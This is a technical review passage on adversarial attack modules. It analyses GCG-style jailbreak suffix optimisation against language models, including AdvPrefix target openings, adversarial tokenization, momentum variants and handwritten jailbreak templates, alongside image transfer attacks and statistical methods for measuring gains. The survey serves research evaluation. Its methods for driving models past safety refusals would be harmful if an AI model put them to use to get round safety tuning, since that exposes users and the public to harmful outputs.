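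Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the response because a request has many possible answers, and any of them would suit the attacker. They expect that once a model begins to comply, it will continue. Targeting only the first token would be even easier, but a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject so that the model agrees to something harmless.

Suppose the opening has three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and, once the first is in place, gives each of the other two 0.9. The loss is 4.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 4.8. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, where the model in effect either complies or refuses.

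To lower the loss, the attacker wants to know how each of the two million replacements would change it. Estimating this from the gradient takes little computation. The network represents a token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, but it can also process vectors containing other numbers, even though they don't correspond to any text. One backward pass therefore gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position. If $g_{i,b}$ is the slope for token $b$ at position $i$, replacing token $a$ with $b$ there should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$.

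This estimate can be badly wrong because the slope only describes the effect of a small step, and replacing a token is a large one. For example, we can blend a fraction $t$ of a new token into the old one, where only $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ are real text. With one candidate the loss is $2 - t + 3t^2$, and with another it is $2 - 0.2t - 0.5t^2$. The slopes at the start are −1 and −0.2, so the first candidate looks five times better. But fully replacing the token raises the loss from 2 to 4 with the first candidate and lowers it to 1.3 with the second.

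GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. In each round, the attacker lists promising replacements at every position, samples from these lists, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. These runs account for most of the computation.

GCG is itself a small change to an older attack, AutoPrompt, which first picks one position and then considers replacements only there. With the same number of trial runs per round, AutoPrompt made the open model Vicuna produce an exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

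### What counts as success

Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a classifier has given the wrong label, and early work avoided making that decision. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. This test counts gibberish as a successful attack, and it misses full answers that mention in passing that the activity is illegal.

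Later studies use another language model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced AdvPrefix, compared three such judges with their own labels for 800 answers from GCG attacks on four models. For Google's Gemma-2, they labeled about 10% of the answers harmful, while the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%. The overestimates came from answers that began by complying and then broke off or turned into something harmless, not from plain refusals.

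Such answers also show that GCG's loss is an imperfect objective. Zhu and colleagues found that runs with a lower final loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They then wrote the target opening into the model's answer themselves, matching the best result any search for that opening could achieve. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate rose only slightly. An attack can thus achieve a low loss or a high match rate (the share of attempts in which the model produces the exact target text) without producing a harmful answer.

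### The parts a module can replace

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source toolbox for this kind of search, divides an attack into four components: the model, the loss, the search procedure, and the input text with its target response. Dividing these components further is useful for modules.

A module can change an attack's search procedure, its objective, or its target response. The search procedure determines which replacements the attacker tries and which one to keep. An attack called MAC changes this part of GCG by adding momentum. The objective is the loss, the number that the search lowers. A module can change how the loss treats the target tokens, or add a term for something inside the model, such as how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests and influences refusal. The target response is the opening that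 the attack tries to make the model produce, and a module can change it without changing the loss formula.

A module can change the starting point, which is the suffix before the first round. This is usually random tokens or filler, but a module may start from a handwritten jailbreak instead. A module can also change the template, which is the fixed text around the request and the suffix, or the backward pass, as the Skip Gradient Method does on images. *SlotGCG* (2026) also varies the position of the adversarial tokens, which most variants of GCG put at the end of the prompt.

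Many published attacks change several of these parts at once. I-GCG, for example, changes the target response, the number of tokens replaced per round, and the starting point. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports that I-GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several models. That figure is for all three changes combined, so it doesn't show which of them was responsible for the success.

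### Two image modules in a language model

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) noticed that GCG has a problem similar to the one image modules address. In a transfer attack on images, the attacker uses the source model's gradient in place of the target's. GCG uses a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, to estimate the effect of replacing whole tokens. Both substitutes are imperfect, so a method that improves one might also improve the other.

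Modules for image attacks are meant to raise success on other models, but Li and colleagues wanted to raise success on the model whose gradients they were using, because GCG often fails even on that model. They looked for image methods that work well on transformers, the architecture of current language models, and rejected two that seemed hard to adapt. That left the Skip Gradient Method and the Intermediate Level Attack.

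The Skip Gradient Method needed little adaptation because every block of a language model has skip connections. Weakening the gradient through the other layers raised GCG's match rate on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 72%, and its attack success rate from 38% to 62%. When the researchers weakened the gradient through the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero.

They offer two observations to explain this. In most blocks, the gradient through the skip connection and the gradient through the layers beside it pointed in partly opposite directions, so they weakened each other. They also ran the model on a prompt with one token altered, recorded the signal in each branch, and put it into a run on the original prompt. Swapping the skip connection's signal changed the loss far more than swapping the other branch's. This second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because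 a skip connection carries the accumulated output of all earlier blocks, while the layers beside it add only one block's contribution. Swapping the skip connection's signal should therefore have a larger effect whatever the quality of the gradients.

The Intermediate Level Attack at first lowered the match rate from 54% to 44% when it was copied directly from image attacks, with the disturbance of a middle layer as a guide. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed suffix tokens at random and checked how well the guide predicted the resulting loss. The guide's correlation with the loss was 0.5 or less at every layer, while the ordinary gradient's correlation exceeded 0.8 in the later layers. When applied to single tokens instead of a whole layer, however, the guide predicted the loss better than the gradient did at some positions within the target opening.

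They therefore used the guide at only one token position and left the gradient unchanged elsewhere. They also recomputed the guide from the current suffix in each round, so they did not need the preliminary attack that the image version requires. This version reached a match rate of 70% and a success rate of 59%. The principle carried over to text, but the published module had to be modified first, based on a diagnosis specific to language models.

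The table gives attack success rates on 100 requests. Li and colleagues added the modules to a version of GCG that tries far fewer replacements per round than the original. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced search took three minutes per suffix instead of 85.

| Model | Original GCG (%) | Reduced GCG (%) | With Skip Gradient (%) | With Intermediate Level (%) | With both (%) | Gain over reduced (points) | Difference from original (points) |
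|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44 | 38 | 62 | 59 | 68 | 30 | 24 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 33 | 43 | 48 | 52 | 19 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92 | 74 | 88 | 80 | 93 | 19 | 1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 61 | 59 | 64 | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |

The main gain, from 38% to 68%, comes from the modules, since nothing else changed. However, an attacker with more time could have reached 44% without them. On Mistral, the original search does almost as well as the reduced search with both modules, so the modules mostly save computing time there. The modules' gains also overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where they add 24 and 21 points separately but only 30 together.

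Li and colleagues also made universal suffixes, each from ten requests, and tried them on 510 others. Results varied so much between runs that they repeated each attack ten times. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the modules to GCG raised the average from 26.7% to 60.3%. The ten runs of GCG alone ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%, and the ten with the modules from 35.2% to 86.9%, so someone who ran each attack once could have concluded that the modules made GCG worse. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests with its own procedure, the average gain on the same model was 12.5 points instead of 33.6.

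Wang and colleagues describe the second adaptation to language models in the long version of their paper on the Skip Gradient Method. They stayed closer to the original purpose by making suffixes on Vicuna-7B and testing them on four other open models. In one setting they fitted a separate suffix to each request, and in the other they fitted one suffix to several requests and tested it on new ones.

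| Target model | One request: GCG (%) | With Skip Gradient (%) | Gain (points) | Several requests: GCG (%) | With Skip Gradient (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 6.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 56.5 | 61.5 | 5.0 | 50.5 | 70.0 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Stable-Vicuna-13B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

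All eight gains are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect, but their sizes are much less certain because each figure averages only two runs. The largest gain, 38 points on Stable-Vicuna, starts from an unusually low GCG success rate of 10.5%, compared with 31.5% in the other setting. GCG's results varied widely over ten runs in Li and colleagues' experiments, so two unlucky runs could account for part of that gap. On Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the source model, the success rate in the second setting tripled but reached only 6%.

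### AdvPrefix: replacing the target response

With AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues replace the standard opening with one suited to the target model. Llama-3, for instance, rarely begins an answer with the first word of the standard opening, so the search spends effort on an unnatural phrase. AdvPrefix selects openings to which the target model already assigns a fairly high probability and which it tends to follow with a full and relevant answer. The search can aim for one such opening or any of several.

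Zhu and colleagues offer AdvPrefix as a plug-and-play module. They tested it with GCG, which they ran on a suffix and on the whole prompt, and with AutoDAN, an attack that writes its prompt token by token and uses a language model's predictions to keep the text natural. The table shows success rates with the standard opening and with a single opening from AdvPrefix, as scored by their own judge.

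| Target model | GCG, suffix only (%) | GCG, whole prompt (%) | AutoDAN, whole prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0 → 24.0 | 42.1 → 72.6 | 26.3 → 39.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 → 54.6 | 14.1 → 79.5 | 5.2 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 45.0 | 47.0 → 58.9 | 51.0 → 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2 → 42.0 | 7.4 → 51.2 | 19.7 → 36.0 |

The rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 highlighted in the paper's abstract is the whole-prompt result. With the more usual suffix, the success rate rises to 54.6%, or to about 70% if the suffix is longer. All twelve gains are positive, ranging from 8.6 to 72.7 points. This is better support for a plug-and-play claim than most modules have, because AutoDAN works quite differently from GCG, although both still use the probability of a chosen opening to the model's response to guide their search.

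The module works partly by reducing refusals and partly by improving what follows the opening, and the balance differs by model. With the suffix attack on Llama-3, refusals fell from 45.6% to 23.7% of attempts and incomplete answers from 22.1% to 4.1%. On Gemma-2, refusals rose from 4% to 17%, but off-topic or unrealistic answers fell from 67.8% to 35%.

The choice of opening also affects how much a stronger search can achieve. Doubling the suffix length gives the search more room. On the three newer models, this changed success by −1.7 to +3.6 points with the standard opening and raised it by 8.5 to 15.1 points with AdvPrefix. A test that uses a poor opening could therefore miss the benefit of a better search procedure.

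Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the openings and to score the attacks, which favours openings that this judge scores highly. They report that the relative improvements also held with the three other judges, so this bias can't explain the whole effect. Only the selection procedure carries over from one model to another, so an attacker with a new target has to select the openings again.

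### Fourteen search procedures with equal computation

These papers tested their modules on different models, with different requests and judges. Ben-Tov and Sharif used their toolbox to compare 14 search procedures under the same conditions. They kept GCG's loss, the target responses and the random starting suffixes the same, and attacked four open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran each procedure 180 times, using 15 harmful requests per model and three random starts per request. They capped each run at roughly the computation of one original GCG run.

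They capped arithmetic operations instead of minutes. This is sensible because their own version of GCG ran about 2.5 times faster than a popular public version, though both used the same algorithm and reached a similar final loss.

In each run, they ranked the procedures by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks, so 1 would mean always best and 14 always worst. PAL, a GCG variant with small changes in how it samples replacements, came first at about 3. MAC, the version with momentum, followed at about 3.5, and GCG averaged about 4.5. Under the statistical test they used, two averages must differ by more than 1.48 for the difference to be significant. PAL's lead over GCG just passes this threshold, but MAC's lead of about one rank does not.

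Even that lead may not be due to momentum alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran each procedure with settings close to those in its own paper. MAC tries fewer replacements per round than GCG, and PAL tries fewer still, so both can run more rounds with the same amount of computation. This compares the published attacks fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of momentum.

A version of PAL that chooses replacements at random instead of by gradient reached about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from GCG's result. This version also tries fewer replacements per round, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the gradient helps. Still, an attacker can do about as well as GCG without computing a gradient, which fits Li and colleagues' complaint that the gradient is a poor guide to replacements.

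The ranking was fairly stable. It correlated at 0.90 with a ranking by the judged harmfulness of the answers, and at 0.98 and 0.91 with rankings made using a third and a tenth of the computation. With a thirtieth, the correlation dropped to 0.58. Zhu and colleagues found no link between lower loss and success, which may differ from the 0.90 result because of what each study compared. They compared runs of one attack with one kind of opening, while Ben-Tov and Sharif compared averages over attacks of very different strength, with more varied openings and another judge.

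The researchers repeated the comparison on a different task, planting passages in a search engine's collection so that they appear for chosen queries. PAL, MAC and GCG again took the first three places, at 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, but the threshold for a significant difference on this task was 2.03, so neither variant significantly beat GCG.

Since PAL and MAC had done best, Ben-Tov and Sharif combined them by adding MAC's momentum to PAL's search. When the methods were ranked again with the combination included, it came first at 3.26, ahead of PAL at 3.49 and MAC at 4.03, but the three are statistically tied. Momentum had made a large difference to attacks on images, but any gain from adding it to an already good text search was too small to establish with 180 runs.

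### Eight enhancements, one at a time

In their second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search procedure fixed and changed the other parts of the attack. They started with MAC and the standard loss, added eight published enhancements one at a time, and attacked one model, Gemma-3-12B. Each version produced 45 suffixes, from 15 requests and three random starts. They then added each suffix to 100 new requests, sent these to the same model, and averaged a judge's scores for the answers. They call this average the suffix's universality.

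| Part replaced | Enhancement | Median universality compared with the base attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Loss that wants each target token to lead all others by a margin | Slightly lower |
| Objective | Loss that ignores target tokens once they are likely enough | Lower |
| Objective | Extra term that draws the model's attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Objective | Extra term that moves activations away from the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
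| Target response | Opening written by a copy of the model with its refusals removed | Over 1.5 times as high |
| Target response | That copy's probabilities for every token of the opening | Over 1.5 times as high |
| Starting point | Handwritten jailbreak | Over twice as high, but more variable |
| Template | Handwritten jailbreak template | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

Changing the target response brought a consistent gain, but changing the loss did not. This agrees with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who used different models and a different way of choosing openings, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

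The template's first place has a simpler explanation, which is that the template is a jailbreak in its own right and the search contributes little. As a control, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the optimised suffix with meaningless filler, which scored 2% when attached to the bare request and 72% inside the template. For every version with the template, optimising the suffix as well added at most about six points to the average. Without the control, the template's score would have seemed to come from the optimisation.

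The finding about losses holds only for suffixes made from a single request. When the researchers fitted each suffix to ten requests, the attention term and the loss that ignores likely tokens both reached about 1.5 times the base attack's median, although both had fallen below it with one request. Target responses from the copy without refusals reached about 2.9 times the median. The effect of combining modules also depended on the number of requests. Adding the attention term to the template, or to the opening from that copy, helped suffixes made from one request but hurt those made from ten.

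The scores measure how well a suffix works on new requests, so a loss that helps only with the request it was fitted to would show no gain. All eight enhancements were tested with the same search procedure on the same model. Results might differ on another model, especially for target responses taken from a modified copy of Gemma-3 itself. The comparison of search procedures covered four models, but each suffix was tested only on the model used to find it. Neither experiment tested whether an enhancement makes a suffix more effective on a model other than the one used to find it.

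## What it means for a module to generalise

Papers on modules often claim that a method "generalises" or "transfers". These words cover at least four different claims, because an attack's success depends on several choices and each claim is about changing a different one.

### Success rate and gain

Let $S(a, m, s, t)$ be the success rate of base attack $a$ with module $m$ when the attacker makes the inputs on source model $s$ and tries them on target model $t$. With $m = \varnothing$, the attacker uses the base attack alone. The gain is the difference the module makes:

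$$G(a, m, s, t) = S(a, m, s, t) - S(a, \varnothing, s, t)$$

The rate also depends on the set of inputs, the perturbation budget and the test of success. The formula leaves these out because a fair comparison holds them fixed.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the target matters. They used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images and counted every image that a target mislabelled. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for attacks that change the update rule. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans the image with an image-generating model before classification. The average covers all thirteen models in the benchmark, including the source.

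| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Nesterov | 100.0 | 66.5 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 40.8 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
| Variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
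| Enhanced momentum | 100.0 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 53.1 | 43.6 | 19.1 | 54.7 |
| PGN | 98.7 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 | 70.6 |
| Maximin expected flatness | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 77.5 |

The gain from adding momentum to I-FGSM is 21.4 points on VGG-16, 7.0 on ViT and 0.9 on the adversarially trained model, although only the target has changed. Any single figure for how much momentum helps is therefore an average over a set of targets, and it depends on which targets are included.

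The adversarially trained model also shows why a success rate needs a baseline. Even the weakest attacks in the table reach about 40% on it, most likely because the model mislabels many of the images without any attack and the benchmark counts those errors as successes.

### Four claims

In the table below, $v$ is a single perturbation or string that the attacker adds to every input, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which it may fail.

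| Claim | What varies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input transfer | The target | $S(a, m, s, t)$ is well above $t$'s failure rate on unaltered inputs, for $t \ne s$ |
| Gain transfer across targets | The target | $G(a, m, s, t) > 0$ for every $t$ in a stated set |
| Gain transfer across base attacks | The base attack | $G(a, m, s, t) > 0$ for every $a$ in a stated set |
| Universality | The input | On one model, $v$ works on a share of at least $1 - \delta$ of all inputs |

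Gain transfer always concerns a module, whereas input transfer can occur without one. Gain transfer also doesn't require inputs to be moved between models. In most of the language-model experiments described so far, the attacker made a new input on each target, so $s$ and $t$ were the same model.

The definition of universality comes from work on images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one small change that would alter a network's label for most natural images. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current perturbation already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image over the decision boundary, adds it to the perturbation, and brings the result back within a size limit. It repeats this until the perturbation changes the labels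 of enough images in the set. With 10,000 images and a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the perturbation for the GoogLeNet network changed the label of 78.9% of 50,000 other images.

Researchers have used the same words for several of these claims. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call transfer between networks "cross-model universality" and describe their perturbations as "doubly universal". *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which applied the idea to text, describes its strings as "transferable across both examples and models", using one adjective for both universality and input transfer. In the title of *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), "universal" refers to transfer between models, although the paper found that many of its strings did work on new requests. *Why do universal adversarial attacks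 work on large language models?* (2023) is clearer, calling a string "input-agnostic" if it works with any input to a given model and "model-agnostic" if it works across models.

### Gains that change sign

An average gain above zero doesn't show that a module's gains carry over across targets, because larger gains on some targets can offset losses on others. Replacing ordinary momentum with Nesterov momentum, for example, raises the benchmark average from 38.3% to 40.0% but lowers success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 12.7%. That drop is only six images out of a thousand and could easily be due to chance.

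Translation, the module that blurs the gradient, is a much clearer example. When Wang and colleagues added it to momentum I-FGSM, the average success rate rose only from 38.3% to 38.8%. Success against DiffPure rose from 13.3% to 32.3%, while success against Swin fell from 28.1% to 19.0%. Of the twelve models other than the source, six became easier to fool, five became harder, and VGG-16 stayed at 57.9%. The average gain over these twelve is 0.7 points, but excluding DiffPure turns it into a loss of 1.0 point.

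Translation is therefore a good choice against a defence like DiffPure but a poor one against a Swin transformer, so the average of 38.8% is of little use to an attacker who expects either one.

Some measures can't record a loss. Meade and colleagues report the success rate with an adversarial string minus the rate for the bare request, and set negative differences to zero. Suppose three strings change a model's rate by +4, −4 and 0 points. The true mean change is zero, but replacing the −4 with zero raises it to 1.3 points. Their measure has the same form as a gain, but it isn't a gain in the sense used here because it compares a whole attack with no attack.

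### One claim without another

A universal perturbation can transfer much less well to other networks. The perturbation that changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% to 46.2% on five other networks. Transfer also depends on direction, so the source and the target are not interchangeable in $S(a, m, s, t)$. A perturbation made on VGG-19 changed 64.0% of labels on a smaller network, VGG-F, but one made on VGG-F changed only 42.1% on VGG-19.

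Language models give a clearer example. Meade and colleagues used GCG to make adversarial strings on Vicuna and related models, then tried them on other open models. On three of these, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the average rise in success was zero, even though the test used the same requests the strings had been fitted to. Yet most strings made on models like Vicuna, which had learned to refuse from example answers, also worked on new requests to the model they were made on, so an attacker could reuse such a string on one model and still get nothing from it on another.

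The reverse is common with images. I-FGSM computes a separate perturbation for each picture, and the perturbed pictures fool VGG-16 36.5% of the time. That result is no evidence that the perturbation for one picture would work on another.

Input transfer doesn't imply a gain from the module either. Of the images made with momentum, 57.9% fool VGG-16 whether or not translation is added, so the images transfer well but the translation module contributes nothing on that target. Conversely, a module can show gains when input transfer isn't required. AdvPrefix, by Zhu and colleagues, produced gains on four language models with three forms of attack, although each prompt only had to work on the model it was made for.

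A gain can also hold across targets but fail across base attacks. For example, momentum strengthened plain I-FGSM but weakened I-FGSM combined with the intermediate-level step on every pair of networks that Huang and colleagues tried.

The best evidence for the opposite case, a module that helps several base attacks on one target but not on another, comes from language models. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) changed how a request is divided into tokens without changing its text. A tokenizer normally splits a word in one standard way, so "penguin" might become "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. Models still understand the unusual divisions, at least when they stay close to the standard one, but safety tuning uses far less text than pre-training and may not cover them. The attacker starts from one division, checks every slightly different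 one, keeps the one that makes a compliant opening most probable, and repeats.

Geh and colleagues used this both as a standalone attack and as a module for three others: GCG, AutoDAN and an attack that uses fixed templates. This AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm and is a different attack from the AutoDAN to which Zhu and colleagues added AdvPrefix. The table shows average scores on the same set of harmful requests without and with the module. The scores are not success rates. They run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model's answers are fuller and more relevant.

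| Base attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare request) | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.015 → 0.214 |
| GCG | 0.073 → 0.113 | 0.170 → 0.167 | 0.044 → 0.236 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 → 0.099 | 0.429 → 0.390 | 0.239 → 0.670 |
| Fixed templates | 0.022 → 0.041 | 0.109 → 0.250 | 0.447 → 0.458 |

On Llama 3, the module helps all three base attacks. With AutoDAN, its effect is +0.039 on Llama 3, −0.039 on Gemma 2, and +0.431 on OLMo 2. A test on Llama 3 alone would have supported a claim that the module works with any attack, and would have missed the loss on Gemma 2.

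The loss also depends on the requests. On two other sets of requests, the module raised AutoDAN's score on Gemma 2 from 0.336 to 0.406 and from 0.294 to 0.352. Claims about gains should therefore be specific to the requests, models and base attacks tested.

### When modules are combined

A base attack that already contains a module is simply another base attack. Asking whether two modules work together is therefore the same as asking whether the gain from one survives a change of base attack. For fixed source and target models, let $S_0$ be the success rate without either module, $S_m$ and $S_n$ the rates with one of them, and $S_{mn}$ the rate with both. The interaction is the gain from $m$ when $n$ is present minus its gain when $n$ is absent:

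$$I = (S_{mn} - S_n) - (S_m - S_0)$$

If $I$ is zero, the two gains add up. If it is positive, each module makes the other more useful. If it is negative, the modules overlap. If $S_{mn}$ is also lower than the better of $S_m$ and $S_n$, the modules interfere, so the attacker would do better to drop one of them.

The two modules that Li and colleagues adapted to GCG overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where $I$ is −15 points. Modules that do different things can still overlap, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If each of two modules alone raises the rate from 50% to 80%, they must overlap by at least 10 points.

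Adversarial tokenization and AutoDAN interact in opposite ways on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Measured from the bare request, the combination's gain exceeds the sum of the two separate gains by 0.232 on OLMo 2 but falls short of it by 0.213 on Llama 3. The combination scores 0.099 on Llama 3, above AutoDAN alone (0.060) but well below tokenization alone (0.275). Across all three attacks and all three sets of requests on Llama 3, each combination beats the attack alone, but none beats tokenization alone.

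Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety tuning included known jailbreaks, intentionally or not. If so, the text of a familiar attack could trigger a refusal that the unusual tokenization alone would have avoided. Another possible cause is that they found the tokenizations on bare requests and reused them unchanged inside the other attacks, where different tokenizations might have worked better. But reuse alone can't explain the difference between the two models, because they did the same on OLMo 2, where the combination with AutoDAN was by far the strongest attack. They tested neither explanation directly.

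A module can improve an attack and still leave it less effective than sending the request unchanged. On Llama 3, with the smallest set of requests, the unchanged request scored 0.272, AutoDAN scored 0.146, and AutoDAN with the module scored 0.169. A paper could truthfully report the increase from 0.146 to 0.169 as a gain.

For image attacks, *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) searched systematically for good combinations of data augmentations, the altered copies of pictures that engineers use in training. It treated resizing, scaling and translation as a single component, which alone averaged 81.8% on eleven other networks with Inception v3 as the source model. Adding greyscale copies raised the average to 87.0%. Adding other augmentations instead lowered it from 81.8%, to 80.1% with sharpening, 73.5% with repainting the picture in another style, and 54.0% with CutMix,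 which pastes in a region of another image.

They then took seven components, including Admix and greyscale, and tested all 128 combinations. They compared every two combinations that differed in one component. Adding the component usually raised the success rate or left it unchanged, a relationship they call "mostly monotonic". The exceptions were sharpening and the change of style, which had also done harm in the simpler test. The best combination contained every component except the change of style.

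This is good evidence that useful augmentations rarely reduce one another's benefits, but much weaker evidence that adding any augmentation helps, because Yun and colleagues chose the seven from those that had done well in their categories. CutMix, which had done the most damage, wasn't among them. A wider search over 48 components also selected only 33, even though the researchers had biased it towards including more. The search wasn't exhaustive, so a larger combination might have done better.

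Combinations with more components also compute more gradients. The basic component uses five altered copies of the image per round, the best of the 128 combinations uses 30, and the combination of 33 uses 165. Two checks count against the idea that the extra copies, rather than the choice of augmentations, explain the pattern. Giving the older attacks more copies barely improved them, and the combination of 33 did about as well when it used only 30 of its 165 copies in each round.

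How an attacker combines modules can matter more than which modules they choose. Yun and colleagues mostly applied augmentations in parallel, averaging the gradients from separately altered copies of a picture. Earlier attacks applied them in series, putting each copy through one alteration after another. With the same augmentations, the parallel version averaged 88.9% and the serial version 26.1%, probably because repeated alteration ruins the picture. Inception v3 labelled 82.4% of the parallel copies correctly but only 21.0% of the serial ones, and gradients from pictures that the source model can't recognise are a poor guide to fooling another model.

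A combination that is better on average can still be worse on a particular target. Going from the smaller combination to the combination of 33 raised average success from 89.6% to 92.6% on normally trained networks and from 85.3% to 91.8% on adversarially trained ones. Against NRP, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, success fell from 65.3% to 55.8%, while an older attack that includes variance tuning reached 80.0%.

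Yun and colleagues also chose their combinations by success on networks that they later used as targets, which favours the combinations in comparisons on those networks. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service not used in the search, the larger combination changed the label of 82.1% of images, compared with 81.3% for the best older attack and 76.5% for the smaller combination. The larger combination had a much bigger advantage on a group of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to resist transfer, which were also not used in the search. It succeeded 80.0% of the time at the higher of two budgets, compared with 52.6% for the best older attack.

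## How transfer is measured, and where measurements mislead

A module's gain is the difference between two success rates, so anything besides the module that differs between the two runs can create an apparent gain or hide a real one. When researchers repeated published comparisons under stricter conditions, many gains shrank and some became losses.

### A protocol for testing a module

A sound test has six steps:

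1. Fix the base attack, the perturbation budget, the source model, the inputs and the test of success. For a language model, also fix the number of tries per request and the length of the answers.
2. Choose the settings on separate inputs and separate models, with as much effort for the base attack as for the module.
3. Run the attack with and without the module on the same inputs, with the same amount of computation.
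4. Try the results on targets that played no part in the earlier steps, including some that differ a lot from the source model.
5. Repeat everything with different random seeds.
6. Report the gain on each target, with an interval that shows how much of it could be chance.

Using the same inputs for both runs makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose that out of $N$ inputs, the attack succeeds on $b$ only with the module and on $c$ only without it. The gain and its standard error are then

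$$G = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(G) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With 1,000 images, $b = 80$ and $c = 50$, the gain is 3 points and the standard error is 1.1 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the gain is probably real. If a paper gives only the two success rates, say 30% and 33%, a reader has to treat the runs as unrelated, and the interval widens to between −1.1 and 7.1 points. With the same proportions but only 100 requests, a common number in work on language models, even the paired interval runs from −4 to 10 points.

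These intervals account for the choice of inputs but not for randomness in the attack itself. In the experiment described earlier, ten runs of GCG on one model had success rates ranging from 0.4% to 55.8%. When an attack varies that much, the number of seeds matters more than the number of requests. If five seeds give gains of 2, 9, −1, 6 and 4 points, the mean is 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 8.7.

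### Weak base attacks

Many papers add their module only to I-FGSM or to I-FGSM with momentum. To see what happens with a stronger base attack, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used ten networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, as both sources and targets. Each attack ran for 100 rounds with half the usual perturbation budget. Every target correctly classified all 5,000 original images, so any error on an adversarial image counts as a success for the attack.

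They first searched for a good combination of existing modules. The best one adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. Its average success rate was 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. They then added other modules to both I-FGSM and this combination. The gains below are calculated from the accuracies they report. The first three modules replace the usual loss with one based on a middle layer of the source model.

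| Module | Source models | Gain over I-FGSM (points) | Gain over the stronger attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron attribution | All ten | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| ILA++, a successor to the Intermediate Level Attack | All ten | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Feature importance | All ten | 11.5 | −11.7 |
| Skip Gradient Method | ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| Skip Gradient Method | EfficientNetV2 | 15.8 | 25.2 |

Neuron attribution was the best of the modified gradient computations with I-FGSM, but it didn't improve the stronger attack, even though that attack still failed on 42% of attempts and so had room to improve. The Skip Gradient Method did help the stronger attack. Compared with its gain with I-FGSM, its gain was about a quarter as large with ResNet-50 as the source model, but larger with EfficientNetV2. Tests with plain I-FGSM would therefore have ranked these modules in the wrong order for an attacker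 who already uses good input transformations.

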